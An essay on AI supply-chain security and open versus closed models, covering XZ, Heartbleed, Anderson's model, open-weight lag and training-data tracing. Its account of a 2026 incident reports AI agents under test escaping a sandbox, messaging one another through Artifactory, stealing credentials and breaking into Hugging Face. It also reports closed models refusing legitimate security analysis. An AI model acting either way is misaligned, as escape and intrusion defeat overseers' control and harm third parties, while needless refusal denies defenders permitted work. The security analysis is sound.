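# Open source and industry collaboration in securing AI: transparency, shared checking and supply-chain trust

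## What is an AI system built from, and which parts are open?

The supply chain of an AI system is everything that goes into making and running it: software, data, models and outside services. Most organisations make only a small part of this themselves and assemble the rest from components that others publish, often as open source, meaning that anyone may read, change and share the code. Software companies worked this way long before the current generation of AI. Synopsys found open-source software in 96% of the commercial codebases it analysed in 2024. Nguyen, Le and Babar explain in *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that a software supply chain consists mainly of code that depends on other code, whereas an AI supply chain also contains models, datasets and specialised development platforms.

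### From training data to an answer

A shop that wants an assistant on its website to answer questions about deliveries and returns will almost certainly start from a language model that another developer trained, because only a small number of organisations train one from scratch. The shop's supply chain therefore begins with that developer's data. The developer gathers text from web crawls, outside suppliers and its own records. Programs then filter the text, remove duplicates and cut it into tokens, the short pieces that a language model reads and writes. For part of the data, people or automated systems add labels or rank one answer above another. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) trace the chain stage by stage in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* and point out that the developer relies on outside sources of data just as it relies on outside code. If a crawling service changes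 its rule for removing duplicates, the dataset changes too, and nothing in the developer's own code shows it.

Training code then reads the dataset and adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, over millions of small steps. Developers generally build this code on a framework such as PyTorch, which relies on NVIDIA's software for running calculations on graphics processors. Training produces a file of weights, which developers can share by uploading it to a model hub, a public service for downloading models and datasets. The best known is Hugging Face. In January 2025 Nguyen and colleagues counted 687,653 models there with at least one download and one "like". Only about a quarter had a description with links that might lead to the model's source code.

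The shop's engineers download a model from the hub, and it may well be one that several people have already modified. Someone may have fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Someone else may have averaged its weights with another model's, or rounded them so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Each step produces a new model derived from one or more parent models. Rounding can measurably change the answers, even when the file is still shared under the old name.

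To run the model, the engineers need serving software, such as the open-source program vLLM, which loads the weights and handles requests. They add more code around it, often from a framework such as LangChain. When a customer asks about returning a pair of shoes, this code searches the shop's policy documents, adds the relevant passage and some standing instructions to the question, and sends all of this to the model. If the customer asks where a parcel is, the model can write a structured request for a tool, and an adapter turns that request into a call to the courier's service and returns the result. An AI system that uses tools in this way to carry out tasks is an agent, and some agents can install software and run code. Finally, a filter may check or rewrite the answer before the customer sees it.

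Nearly all the software in this story reaches the shop as packages, which are bundles of reusable code published for others to install. Engineers fetch packages from a registry, a public service such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A package that other software needs is called a dependency, and the dependencies of a dependency are called transitive dependencies. Installing vLLM with one command therefore brings in many packages that the engineer didn't choose and may never have heard of.

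Each package has a maintainer, a person or group with the right to change and release it. Larger projects usually make releases through an automated build pipeline (also called CI/CD, for continuous integration and delivery), which turns the source code into the file that users install and publishes it. The pipeline holds the project's credentials for the registry, so anyone who takes it over can publish under the project's name, as attackers did early in 2026 with LiteLLM, a package for calling different companies' models.

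### How much software this is

Cesarano and Monperrus tried to measure it. They listed the jobs along the chain, such as managing a training run or storing a searchable index, and had a large language model propose open-source projects for each job, with references. They kept a project only if they could confirm its use in production from a primary source, such as a system paper or an AI laboratory's engineering blog. They then checked that every job had at least one project and fixed each project at one released version, which gave them a reference stack of 48 projects.

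For most of the stack, Cesarano and Monperrus used package managers, the programs that install packages, to identify what each project needs. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies across six package systems. Including transitive dependencies, the packages that those dependencies need in turn, brings the count to 11,508 packages. The projects that engineers selected contain 82.6 million lines of code, and their dependencies add another 309 million, nearly four times as many, for a total of about 392 million.

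It seems best to treat the total as an order of magnitude, because it could be too high or too low for a given product. It could be too high because the shop's assistant would not need all 48 projects, and a program that installs a package may use only a small part of it. It could be too low because the researchers did not follow transitive dependencies for components in C and C++, which much low-level AI software uses. They also left out copies of other people's code that projects bundle with their own, and their map of how the projects connect does not show things that programs need only while running, such as graphics drivers. The total does not include datasets or weights, and it does not measure how many of the lines contain flaws.

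Of the 82.6 million lines of code in the chosen projects, 51 million belong to shared infrastructure, which packages programs to run on any machine, builds and deploys them, and monitors them afterwards. Data collection, training and serving all run on this layer, so an attacker who compromises one component may reach all three at once.

Closed AI systems also depend on open-source software. Suppose the shop pays a company for access to a closed model instead of downloading one. It no longer handles weights or serving software, but it still installs the packages that search its documents, assemble the question and call the tools. The company needs frameworks, containers and monitoring as well. Cesarano and Monperrus selected their projects using laboratory blogs and system papers, which are evidence that AI developers run open-source software in production. A poisoned package can therefore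 harm the users of a closed product too. The shop also now relies on a new kind of supplier, which can replace the model without changing its name or asking the shop.

### Files that people can read and files that they cannot

An engineer with enough time could read all 392 million lines, but model weights can't be understood by reading alone. Cesarano and Monperrus base much of their analysis on this difference. They use the word artifact for any lasting object that the software in the chain produces or handles, and they divide artifacts into two kinds. Symbolic artifacts, such as training scripts, container images and configuration files, specify behaviour through logic that a person or a machine wrote. An engineer can work out what one will do by inspecting it or regenerating it from its source. Trained artifacts are model weights and whatever people derive from them. Their behaviour is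 encoded in numbers that result from the data, the training method and some chance, and inspection alone does not reveal it.

Two attacks on the shop show why this matters. In one, an intruder adds a line to a package so that it copies customers' addresses to another server. A reviewer can see the line by comparing the new version with the old one. In the other, an intruder trains the model to give a false answer whenever a certain phrase appears, a hidden behaviour known as a backdoor. Comparing the old and new weights reveals a vast number of small changes, but harmless fine-tuning would also produce these. Repeating the training does not settle the question either, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights, so a mismatch is not a sign of tampering. This is one reason why records of a trained model's origin leave gaps that records for ordinary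 software do not.

This division needs two qualifications. First, Cesarano and Monperrus count prompt templates, the standing instructions that the shop adds to each question, as symbolic because they are plain text. But a template's effect depends on the model that receives it, and nobody can work out that effect from the text alone. Second, ordinary code can in principle be inspected, but that doesn't mean anyone has inspected it, and nobody at the shop will read through 11,508 packages.

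### Degrees of openness

"Open source" has a fairly settled meaning for a software package. The maintainers publish their source code under a suitable licence, which gives everyone else the same material they edit themselves. A model has no single equivalent of source code. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) lists three main components: the training data, the weights, and the code for preparing data and training. A developer can publish any one of these without the others.

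The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, has maintained the standard definition of open-source software for more than two decades. In 2024 it published a separate definition for AI. Under that definition, a system is open source if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, and if the developer releases the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data. That information must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", but the developer need not release all of the data.

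The Initiative sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share data that they can lawfully pass on. For data that is publicly viewable, or available from a third party, perhaps for a fee, they must say where to find it. They must describe data that they cannot share, such as medical records, in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. A model can thus meet the definition even if some of its training data is not released, and it is useful to distinguish such models from fully open ones, whose developers publish all the data, code and weights. The table builds on a component-by-component comparison by the Open Source Initiative.

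| Degree of openness | Weights | Training code | Training data | What an outsider can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | The answers to questions sent through the provider's service |
| Open-weight | Published | Usually withheld | Usually withheld or described only in part | The weights file, and the model's behaviour in any test on the outsider's own machines |
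| Open-source AI (Initiative's definition) | Published | Published | Described in full, published where the law allows | Also the training method and the shareable data |
| Fully open | Published | Published | Published in full | Also every document that the model learned from |

The dispute is over the third row. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2024) called the definition "terrible" because it permits secret training data. He argues that the data is a neural network's source code because it programs the network. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* rejects the comparison because practitioners who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to its data. It adds that requiring all the data would limit open-source AI to a small niche of models that can be trained on open data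 alone.

Both sides have a point, but about different activities. The shop's engineers can adapt a model without seeing its training data. Someone checking whether an attacker planted material in that data has to look at it, because even a thorough description means relying on the developer's word. On security, then, Schneier's objection seems stronger than the Initiative allows. The Initiative claims only that its definition makes full reproducibility possible, not guaranteed.

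Most of the dispute is about models that fall well short of the third row. Critics call it openwashing when a company describes a product as open source but withholds what the term requires. When volunteers tested the Initiative's draft definition, the models that passed were Pythia (from the non-profit EleutherAI), OLMo (from the non-profit Ai2), Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. The Initiative describes these results as part of a learning process and does not certify individual models.

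Licences often cause problems. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Meta's licence for Llama restricts commercial use above a certain number of users and forbids using the model to train competing ones. It is also unclear whether copyright, which software licences rely on, covers a file of weights. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, released a licensing framework for models, OpenMDW 1.1, in May 2026 to deal with this.

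It is doubtful that the Initiative's definition has reduced openwashing. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open-source software, told FOSS Force (2025) that this had been the hope, and he remains a critic. He also argues that if a model remembers conversations, its users become contributors, and many of them would rather keep what they said private. That problem seems to arise only when developers train on users' conversations or release them with the model. Jasser (2026), in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, wants a stricter test than the Initiative's, requiring architecture, training code, weights and training data all to be public and free of restrictions on use. Very few models would pass. Jasser's main example of openwashing is Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which already had a reputation as open source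 in July 2026, when its weights had been promised but not yet released.

In June 2026, the G7 ministers responsible for digital policy called for a shared vocabulary of openness and rejected a simple division into open and closed, TechTarget reports. Such a vocabulary would help anyone choosing a model today. In August 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Initiative's requirements, and none came with the required information about data. An engineer who picks one of the sixteen can test how the model behaves but has no adequate account of its training data. Fully open models do exist, and Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

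## Why might openness make AI more secure, and why might it not?

The oldest argument for openness comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers to assume that the enemy already knows how their cipher works, so that its security depends only on the key. If the enemy captures a key, its owners can issue another, but an army that relied on a secret design would have to build new machines. Cryptographers now routinely publish their ciphers and let strangers attack them for years before anyone depends on them.

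Much of this applies to the online shop's assistant. The password for the courier's service is a key, which the engineers can keep secret and change if it leaks. The standing instructions sent with every question are part of the design, and the engineers should expect some customer to get the model to repeat them. The design is poor if a discount code is safe only because those instructions tell the model not to mention it.

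But Kerckhoffs's principle is about what a design should withstand, and publishing a bad design does not improve it. It is also unclear how the principle applies to model weights. A closed model's safeguards work partly because outsiders cannot get the weights, so the weights resemble a key. Unlike an ordinary key, though, leaked weights can't be replaced, because the stolen copy still works after the developer trains new models. Strictly applied, the principle would require safeguards that hold even when an attacker has the weights. At present they generally don't, which is central to much of the dispute over open weights.

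### Many eyes

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1998), the programmer Eric Raymond claimed that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people read and run a program, any given flaw will be obvious to somebody. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) extends the claim to AI models, arguing that a broad community can examine, test and improve them if the weights are public. Opponents have long replied that attackers can look for flaws too. The argument also depends on enough people actually looking, and two well-known incidents bear on whether they do.

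OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's web servers. One of its features, the heartbeat, lets a computer check that another is still connected by sending it a short message and asking for the message back. The request states how long the message is, and for two years OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was true. This bug, known as Heartbleed, let an attacker send a single word, state its length as 64 kilobytes, and receive the word followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

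A contributor had written the faulty code in 2011. One of the project's core developers reviewed it and missed the mistake, and OpenSSL released the code, which anyone could read, in March 2012. In spring 2014 Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found the flaw while working through OpenSSL's code line by line. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently while improving their own testing tool. At the time OpenSSL had a handful of developers, one of them full-time, and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although many of the world's richest companies relied on it.

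Raymond's defenders can fairly point out that Mehta needed the source code. But Codenomicon's kind of tool also works on closed products, because it sends malformed messages to a running program and checks the responses. The source code was public for two years before anyone reviewed it carefully enough, and most of the people who finally looked were paid by their employers to do so.

In the second case, the attacker planned how to get past the reviewers. XZ Utils is a set of open-source compression tools that most Linux systems include. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements. Other accounts, which investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained that he was too slow and pressed him to share control, which he did. In February 2024, Tan released a version containing a backdoor, a hidden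 way into a computer. On some Linux systems, it let the holder of a secret key run commands through the program that handles remote logins.

Tan had disguised most of the malicious code as test data. The script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public repository, where reviewers normally read the source. The volunteers who package software for Linux distributions built their packages from the archive.

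Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who develops the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor in XZ by accident. While measuring performance, he noticed that remote logins took about half a second when they should have taken a fraction of that. He traced the delay to XZ and reported the backdoor on a public mailing list on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the compromised version was released. By then several distributions had included the backdoor in their test versions, but it had reached hardly any of the stable versions that most servers run.

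Openness let Freund trace the problem from one component to the next and publish his findings without asking a vendor's permission. It also helped Tan, because open projects let strangers earn the right to make releases. Nobody caught the backdoor by reading the source, and a more careful attacker might have avoided the delay that led to its discovery. I would not estimate how often openness works from two famous discoveries, because nobody knows how many flaws remain unfound in open code, or how many the owners of closed products have quietly found and fixed.

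### Anderson's equivalence

The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under ideal conditions, openness makes no difference to a system's security because it helps attackers and defenders equally.

He starts from the premise that testers find the obvious flaws first, perhaps one that causes a failure every ten minutes and then one that takes 42 minutes to appear. After a million hours, they have probably found most of the flaws that cause a failure more than once every million hours. Reliability therefore grows roughly in proportion to the hours of testing, as a 1980s study of IBM's mainframe software had already found.

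To make this exact, suppose that an hour of testing has a small probability p of exposing a particular flaw. The flaw survives t hours of testing with a probability of about e^(−pt), so it adds p × e^(−pt) to the program's failure rate at that point. A large program contains many flaws with very different values of p. Each one's contribution eventually falls very fast, but rarer flaws always remain behind the common ones, so the total falls slowly. Anderson shows that over a wide range of t it comes to about

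failure rate ≈ K/t

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. A "failure" here can be any event of interest, including an attacker finding a usable flaw.

Take K = 1 and t = 1,000 hours. If the source is public, attackers find a flaw about once every 1,000 hours. Now suppose that the owner hides the source, which makes every flaw L = 10 times harder to find. Attackers work at a tenth of their former speed, and if nothing else changed they would find a flaw once every 10,000 hours. But the testers have had the same handicap from the start. Their 1,000 hours achieved only as much as 100 hours with the source would have done, and they left more flaws behind, enough for an attacker with the source to find one every 100 hours. An attacker without it takes ten times as long, which is 1,000 hours again. In symbols, the two effects of L cancel:

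(1/L) × K/(t/L) = K/t

So the closed product contains more flaws, but each is harder to find. The value of 10 is only there to make the arithmetic easy. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, which gives a fuller version of the argument, cites an estimate of between 3 and 5 for mature software.

Anderson meant the result as a way of finding out when openness matters, though some readers took it to mean that openness never does. The cancellation holds only if there are enough flaws for statistics to apply, the flaws are independent, people find them at random, somebody fixes each one as soon as it is found, and secrecy slows testers and attackers equally. The table keeps K at 1 and changes one thing at a time.

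| Who has the source, and what happens | Testing, in hours with the source | Attackers' speed | Attackers find a flaw about once every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has it | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 hours |
| Neither testers nor attackers have it | 100 | 1/10 | 1,000 hours |
| Only the testers have it | 1,000 | 1/10 | 10,000 hours |
| Everyone has it, but testers put in only 100 hours | 100 | 1 | 100 hours |
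| Everyone has it, but users have installed only the fixes from the first 500 hours | 500 | 1 | 500 hours |

When only the testers have the source code, secrecy makes attackers take ten times as long to find a flaw, and most companies work this way. Anderson replies that a company has few testers of its own, and that customers trying early versions soon do far more testing. Suppose the staff test for 1,000 hours, and outsiders without the source then test for 100,000 hours, which is worth 10,000 hours with it. Attackers then find a flaw once every 110,000 hours. If everyone had the source throughout, they would find one every 101,000 hours, so secrecy still helps, but by less than a tenth. However, Anderson was writing when testers were paid staff. A company that can have AI agents test its private source code continuously may keep more of the advantage than he allowed.

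The row with only 100 hours of testing resembles OpenSSL before 2014. Effort can also be unequal in the other direction. Anderson thought that people might write more careful code if they knew strangers would read it, or report faults more readily to a volunteer project than to a company. He worried most about systems with very many rare flaws. In his example, a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to appear. An attacker who can use any of them needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who works for a million hours has only about one chance in a thousand of having already removed the flaw that the attacker finds.

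Slow patching does harm whether or not the source is open, but in different ways. When an open project publishes a fix, attackers can read it, find the flaw, and attack users who have not yet updated. A closed vendor can avoid this by saying little, but it can also leave the flaw unfixed. Anderson and his colleagues once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing internally about which department was to blame.

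The argument is weaker for model weights, because reading them does not reveal what the model will do. Having the weights still helps testers somewhat, since they can run as many experiments as they like without the developer's knowledge or consent. But attackers can use the same file to calculate which inputs will defeat the model's safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that having the weights makes testers twice as fast and attackers ten times as fast. The 1,000 hours of testing then achieve what 2,000 would have, which would double the time attackers need to find a flaw from 1,000 hours to 2,000. But because attackers are ten times as fast, they need only 200. Flaws are also harder to repair, because the developer has to retrain the model to change its behaviour, and people who downloaded the old version keep it. If someone has hidden a behaviour in the weights, random testing may never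 trigger it.

Anderson's model also covers only flaws in the system itself. A capable AI model can be used to find flaws in other people's systems, and his equation does not cover who gains from releasing such a tool.

### Depending on one supplier

The supplier of the shop's closed model can withdraw it, as well as change it, without asking the shop. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), Anthropic pulled its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June 2026, shortly after their launch, at the US government's request. A model file stored on the shop's own server would have kept working. The Linux Foundation adds that when everyone uses a few closed models, those models are single points of failure and can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

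This argument has considerable merit, but a supplier that can alter a closed model can also repair it, and every customer gets the correction at once. With an open-weight model, the shop's engineers must hear about the problem, download a new version, check that it still answers questions about returns correctly, and install it. Open models can be single points of failure too, if thousands of companies build on the same one. The shop may also exchange one political risk for another. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and SiliconANGLE describes reports that the US administration might stop American firms from using them.

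### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 the argument shifted from suppliers to defence. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the model hub's internal systems. The agent submitted a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's dataset-processing software, which let it run its own commands on one of the company's machines. It then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of internal servers over a weekend.

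Language models that sorted Hugging Face's security alerts helped flag the break-in. The company's staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and they checked the company's own published packages and found them clean. At that point they did not know whose model was behind the attack.

To find out what the agent had done, Hugging Face needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models from commercial providers, but the work involved submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days,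 and that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in the log left its systems.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing how well several of them could break into computer systems, using a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) called ExploitGym, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work for the test. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They were allowed to install packages through Artifactory, a product that keeps local copies of packages from public registries. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to get out of the sandbox.

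In August 2026 Schneier, in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduced the summary of a technical timeline that Hugging Face had published in late July. By then the company had recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions from 9 to 13 July. The agent first took over a testing program that a customer of another cloud company, Modal, had left exposed, and attacked Hugging Face from there rather than directly from OpenAI. The only customer content it opened was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noted that most of the actions failed. She also reported that the closed models Hugging Face had tried first, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, had "refused a large part of that work".

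OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains the intrusion as a search for proper solutions to the test's tasks. Most of the agents already had the answers, which they had worked out from material published online, but they kept searching because they had read that the benchmark checks whether a solver used the intended method. Hugging Face inferred instead that they were trying to steal the answers. OpenAI's own version of the test did not check the method, and the intrusion added nothing to the agents' scores. Of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident, 93% came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

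The agents had been misusing Artifactory since May, first to leave messages for one another and then to reach the internet. One team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled an Artifactory outage in early July did not understand what it meant. They rebuilt the service and the tests resumed. An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to the agents, and OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

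### Who draws which lesson

Hugging Face concluded that defenders should choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before an emergency. It added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in a statement that OpenAI published, saying that AI safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively, with broad access to AI for every defender".

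Supporters of open models made larger claims. The Linux Foundation told policymakers that the defenders could analyse the attack and fix the problem "only because of their access to open models". NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* (2026), which announced a group of companies promoting open security tools, credits GLM-5.2 with helping to analyse and contain the intrusion. Hugging Face's disclosure credits the model only with the analysis. Closing flaws and replacing credentials are ordinary engineering work, and the disclosure doesn't say that either depended on GLM-5.2. Without the model, the investigation would probably have been slower, perhaps by days, and such a delay matters when an intruder may still be inside.

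David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, drew a lesson about competition. SiliconANGLE quotes him as saying that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. He pointed to a developer who said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 serious security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused the job. Nobody seems to have checked that claim independently, but The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) includes a similar complaint. Its opening letter describes how the writer asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for a security review of his team's own open-source project. One stopped partway, and with the other he would have had to accept a less capable model.

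These refusals depend on where a company sets its filters, which it can change. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has such strict safeguards because Anthropic built it on the very capable Claude Mythos. When the model was new, even the question "What is protein?" triggered them. Anthropic has said it is adjusting the rate of false alarms. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models. If the right provider had had such an arrangement in place on 9 July, the refusals might not have happened.

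I therefore think the second benefit Hugging Face mentioned is the stronger argument for open weights. A provider can learn to recognise defenders, but to use its service they still have to send it the attack log, which contains live credentials. Only running a model on their own machines avoids this, and that usually requires open weights. It is also expensive. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion weights, and a company like Hugging Face can afford the hardware to run it, but our shop probably can't and would have to rent machines or use a smaller model.

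OpenAI drew its main lesson about its own testing, and promised to isolate its models more tightly and monitor them more closely. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging the company under American computer crime law, and said the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. On either view, a closed laboratory failed to contain what it was testing, and it is hard to see how publishing or withholding weights would have prevented that.

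OpenAI says the incident shows advanced models finding new ways into real systems without access to the source code. If so, AI is shrinking L, the factor in Anderson's calculation by which secrecy slows an attacker, and closed source code protects less than it used to. The evidence is slightly weaker than OpenAI suggests, because Hugging Face's reconstruction shows that the first flaw gave the agent a copy of the source code of the program it was attacking, before it used the second flaw to run commands. But the agent still had to find the first flaw without that copy.

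### The case against open weights

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sets out the opposing case in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The company behind a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a user, improve a filter when somebody finds a way round it, or withdraw the model. These measures all depend on controlling access, so a company permanently loses them when it publishes the weights. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people with the weights can often train it to stop refusing. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past this by asking a few more times.

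After the July breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had driven most of the attack, and restricted researchers' access to it. Nobody could do that to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

NVIDIA replies that closed models carry risks too, and that keeping weights secret will not stop a determined attacker. The July breach partly supports this, since the models behind the attack were closed, but OpenAI had switched off their usual safeguards for a test. Ordinary customers of a closed model face those safeguards, whereas anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards. The Linux Foundation concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. That seems right, but it does not show that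 defenders gain more from openness than attackers do. Attackers need only one way in, as Anderson's million rare flaws illustrate, and they do not have to wait for anyone to install a patch.

How urgent this is depends on how capable the open models are. AISI compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short hacking problems, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. AISI also uses longer exercises, in which a model must carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. In the one it describes in detail, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. SiliconANGLE's statement that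 GLM-5.2 matches Fable 5 therefore looks too generous.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says this gap had widened slightly since October 2025, while AISI found its own gap narrowing. Both can be true because AISI measures only hacking skills and warns against drawing conclusions about anything else. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. That is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the tests and models were different, so I would not take it as a sign that the gap is growing again.

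All these estimates have weaknesses. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so doing well on them does not guarantee success against a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests an error in the other direction. It compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it adds that some services hosting open models may run them badly, making them look worse.

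AISI thinks the lag matters because it gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before anyone can download an equally capable model and strip out its safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July breach, came out that month. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model of similar skill will appear between November 2026 and February 2027. AISI cautions that the recent past may be a poor guide, because two closed models made unusually large jumps in April 2026 and nobody knows how quickly open models will repeat them. OpenAI, which has seen more of its own models' abilities than outsiders have, expects open models to match those in the July breach "soon".

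## How do open labs and communities check models and data?

Anyone who has a model's weights can test how it behaves, but the results don't show why it behaves that way. Suppose the shop's assistant tells customers that they may return worn shoes, which the policy forbids. The engineers can ask the question in many ways and record the answers. They would need to search the training data to find out where the model picked up the idea, and they would need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, to find out when. If they also had the training code, they could change the data, repeat part of the training and see whether the fault goes away. Such studies therefore depend on the few fully open models.

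EleutherAI made this kind of research practical in 2023 with Pythia, a set of models of different sizes trained on the same public data in the same order, so researchers could compare small and large models at the same point in training. Ai2 followed in 2024 with the first OLMo models and their training data. *Dolma* (2024), which describes that data, notes that Pythia had learned from just over a tenth as many tokens as even a small trial version of OLMo. Ai2 (2025) released the whole 5.9-trillion-token dataset for Olmo 3, which came out in November 2025. A year later, Ai2 said that language models had changed substantially since Pythia and began releasing Olmicro, five small models with checkpoints from throughout their training.

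Ai2's *Olmo 3* paper lists Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus as fully open too. According to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released six models with up to 375 billion weights in September 2026, along with their training data, code and checkpoints.

### Tracing an answer to its training data

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in an OLMo model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data. In one example, the model writes that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool highlights those words and lists documents that contain them. For most web pages, the user can look up the original address and judge whether the site is reliable.

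The version of OLMo 2 in the paper was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Searching all of that text from scratch for every answer would take too long, so the tool uses an index built in advance. The index lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find the longest match that starts at "The space needle", the tool looks up where the answer's text from that point on would fall in this order. The longest match must be at one of the two neighbouring entries. Each step of the search halves the list, so about 42 steps are enough. The tool runs this search from every token of the answer at once and discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

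Most matches are stock phrases, which say little about where the answer came from. The tool therefore gives each match a value by multiplying together how common its tokens are in the training data:

value = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token n)

If each token makes up a thousandth of the data, a three-token match has a value of 10⁻⁹ and a ten-token match has a value of 10⁻³⁰. A low value therefore means that a match is long or contains rare words. The tool keeps the matches with the lowest values, one for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens. It fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks the documents by how much distinctive vocabulary they share with the question and answer. All but the last steps take about four and a half seconds.

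The documents are often only loosely related to the answer. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, the first document listed averaged 1.82 and the first five averaged 1.50. They also warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned about the Space Needle from thousands of pages with different wording.

The tool also has trouble finding sources whose wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code after renaming the variables. It did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share. An attacker who planted false material in many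 different wordings would presumably be hard to trace for the same reason.

Influence functions come closer to showing cause, because they estimate how much each training document affected an answer. Liu and colleagues consider them to require too much computation to run over trillions of tokens. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes two researchers who used them more narrowly, to estimate which kinds of document shaped Olmo's answers to questions about people's beliefs, emotions and intentions.

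### From a fault to its cause

The best example of what full openness allows is an unintended fault in OLMo 2. *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (2026) reports that the model refused certain harmful requests but complied when the same request came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". The fault arose in preference training, in which the developer marks one answer in each pair as better and adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more likely. Some of the pairs had trained the model to comply in these cases.

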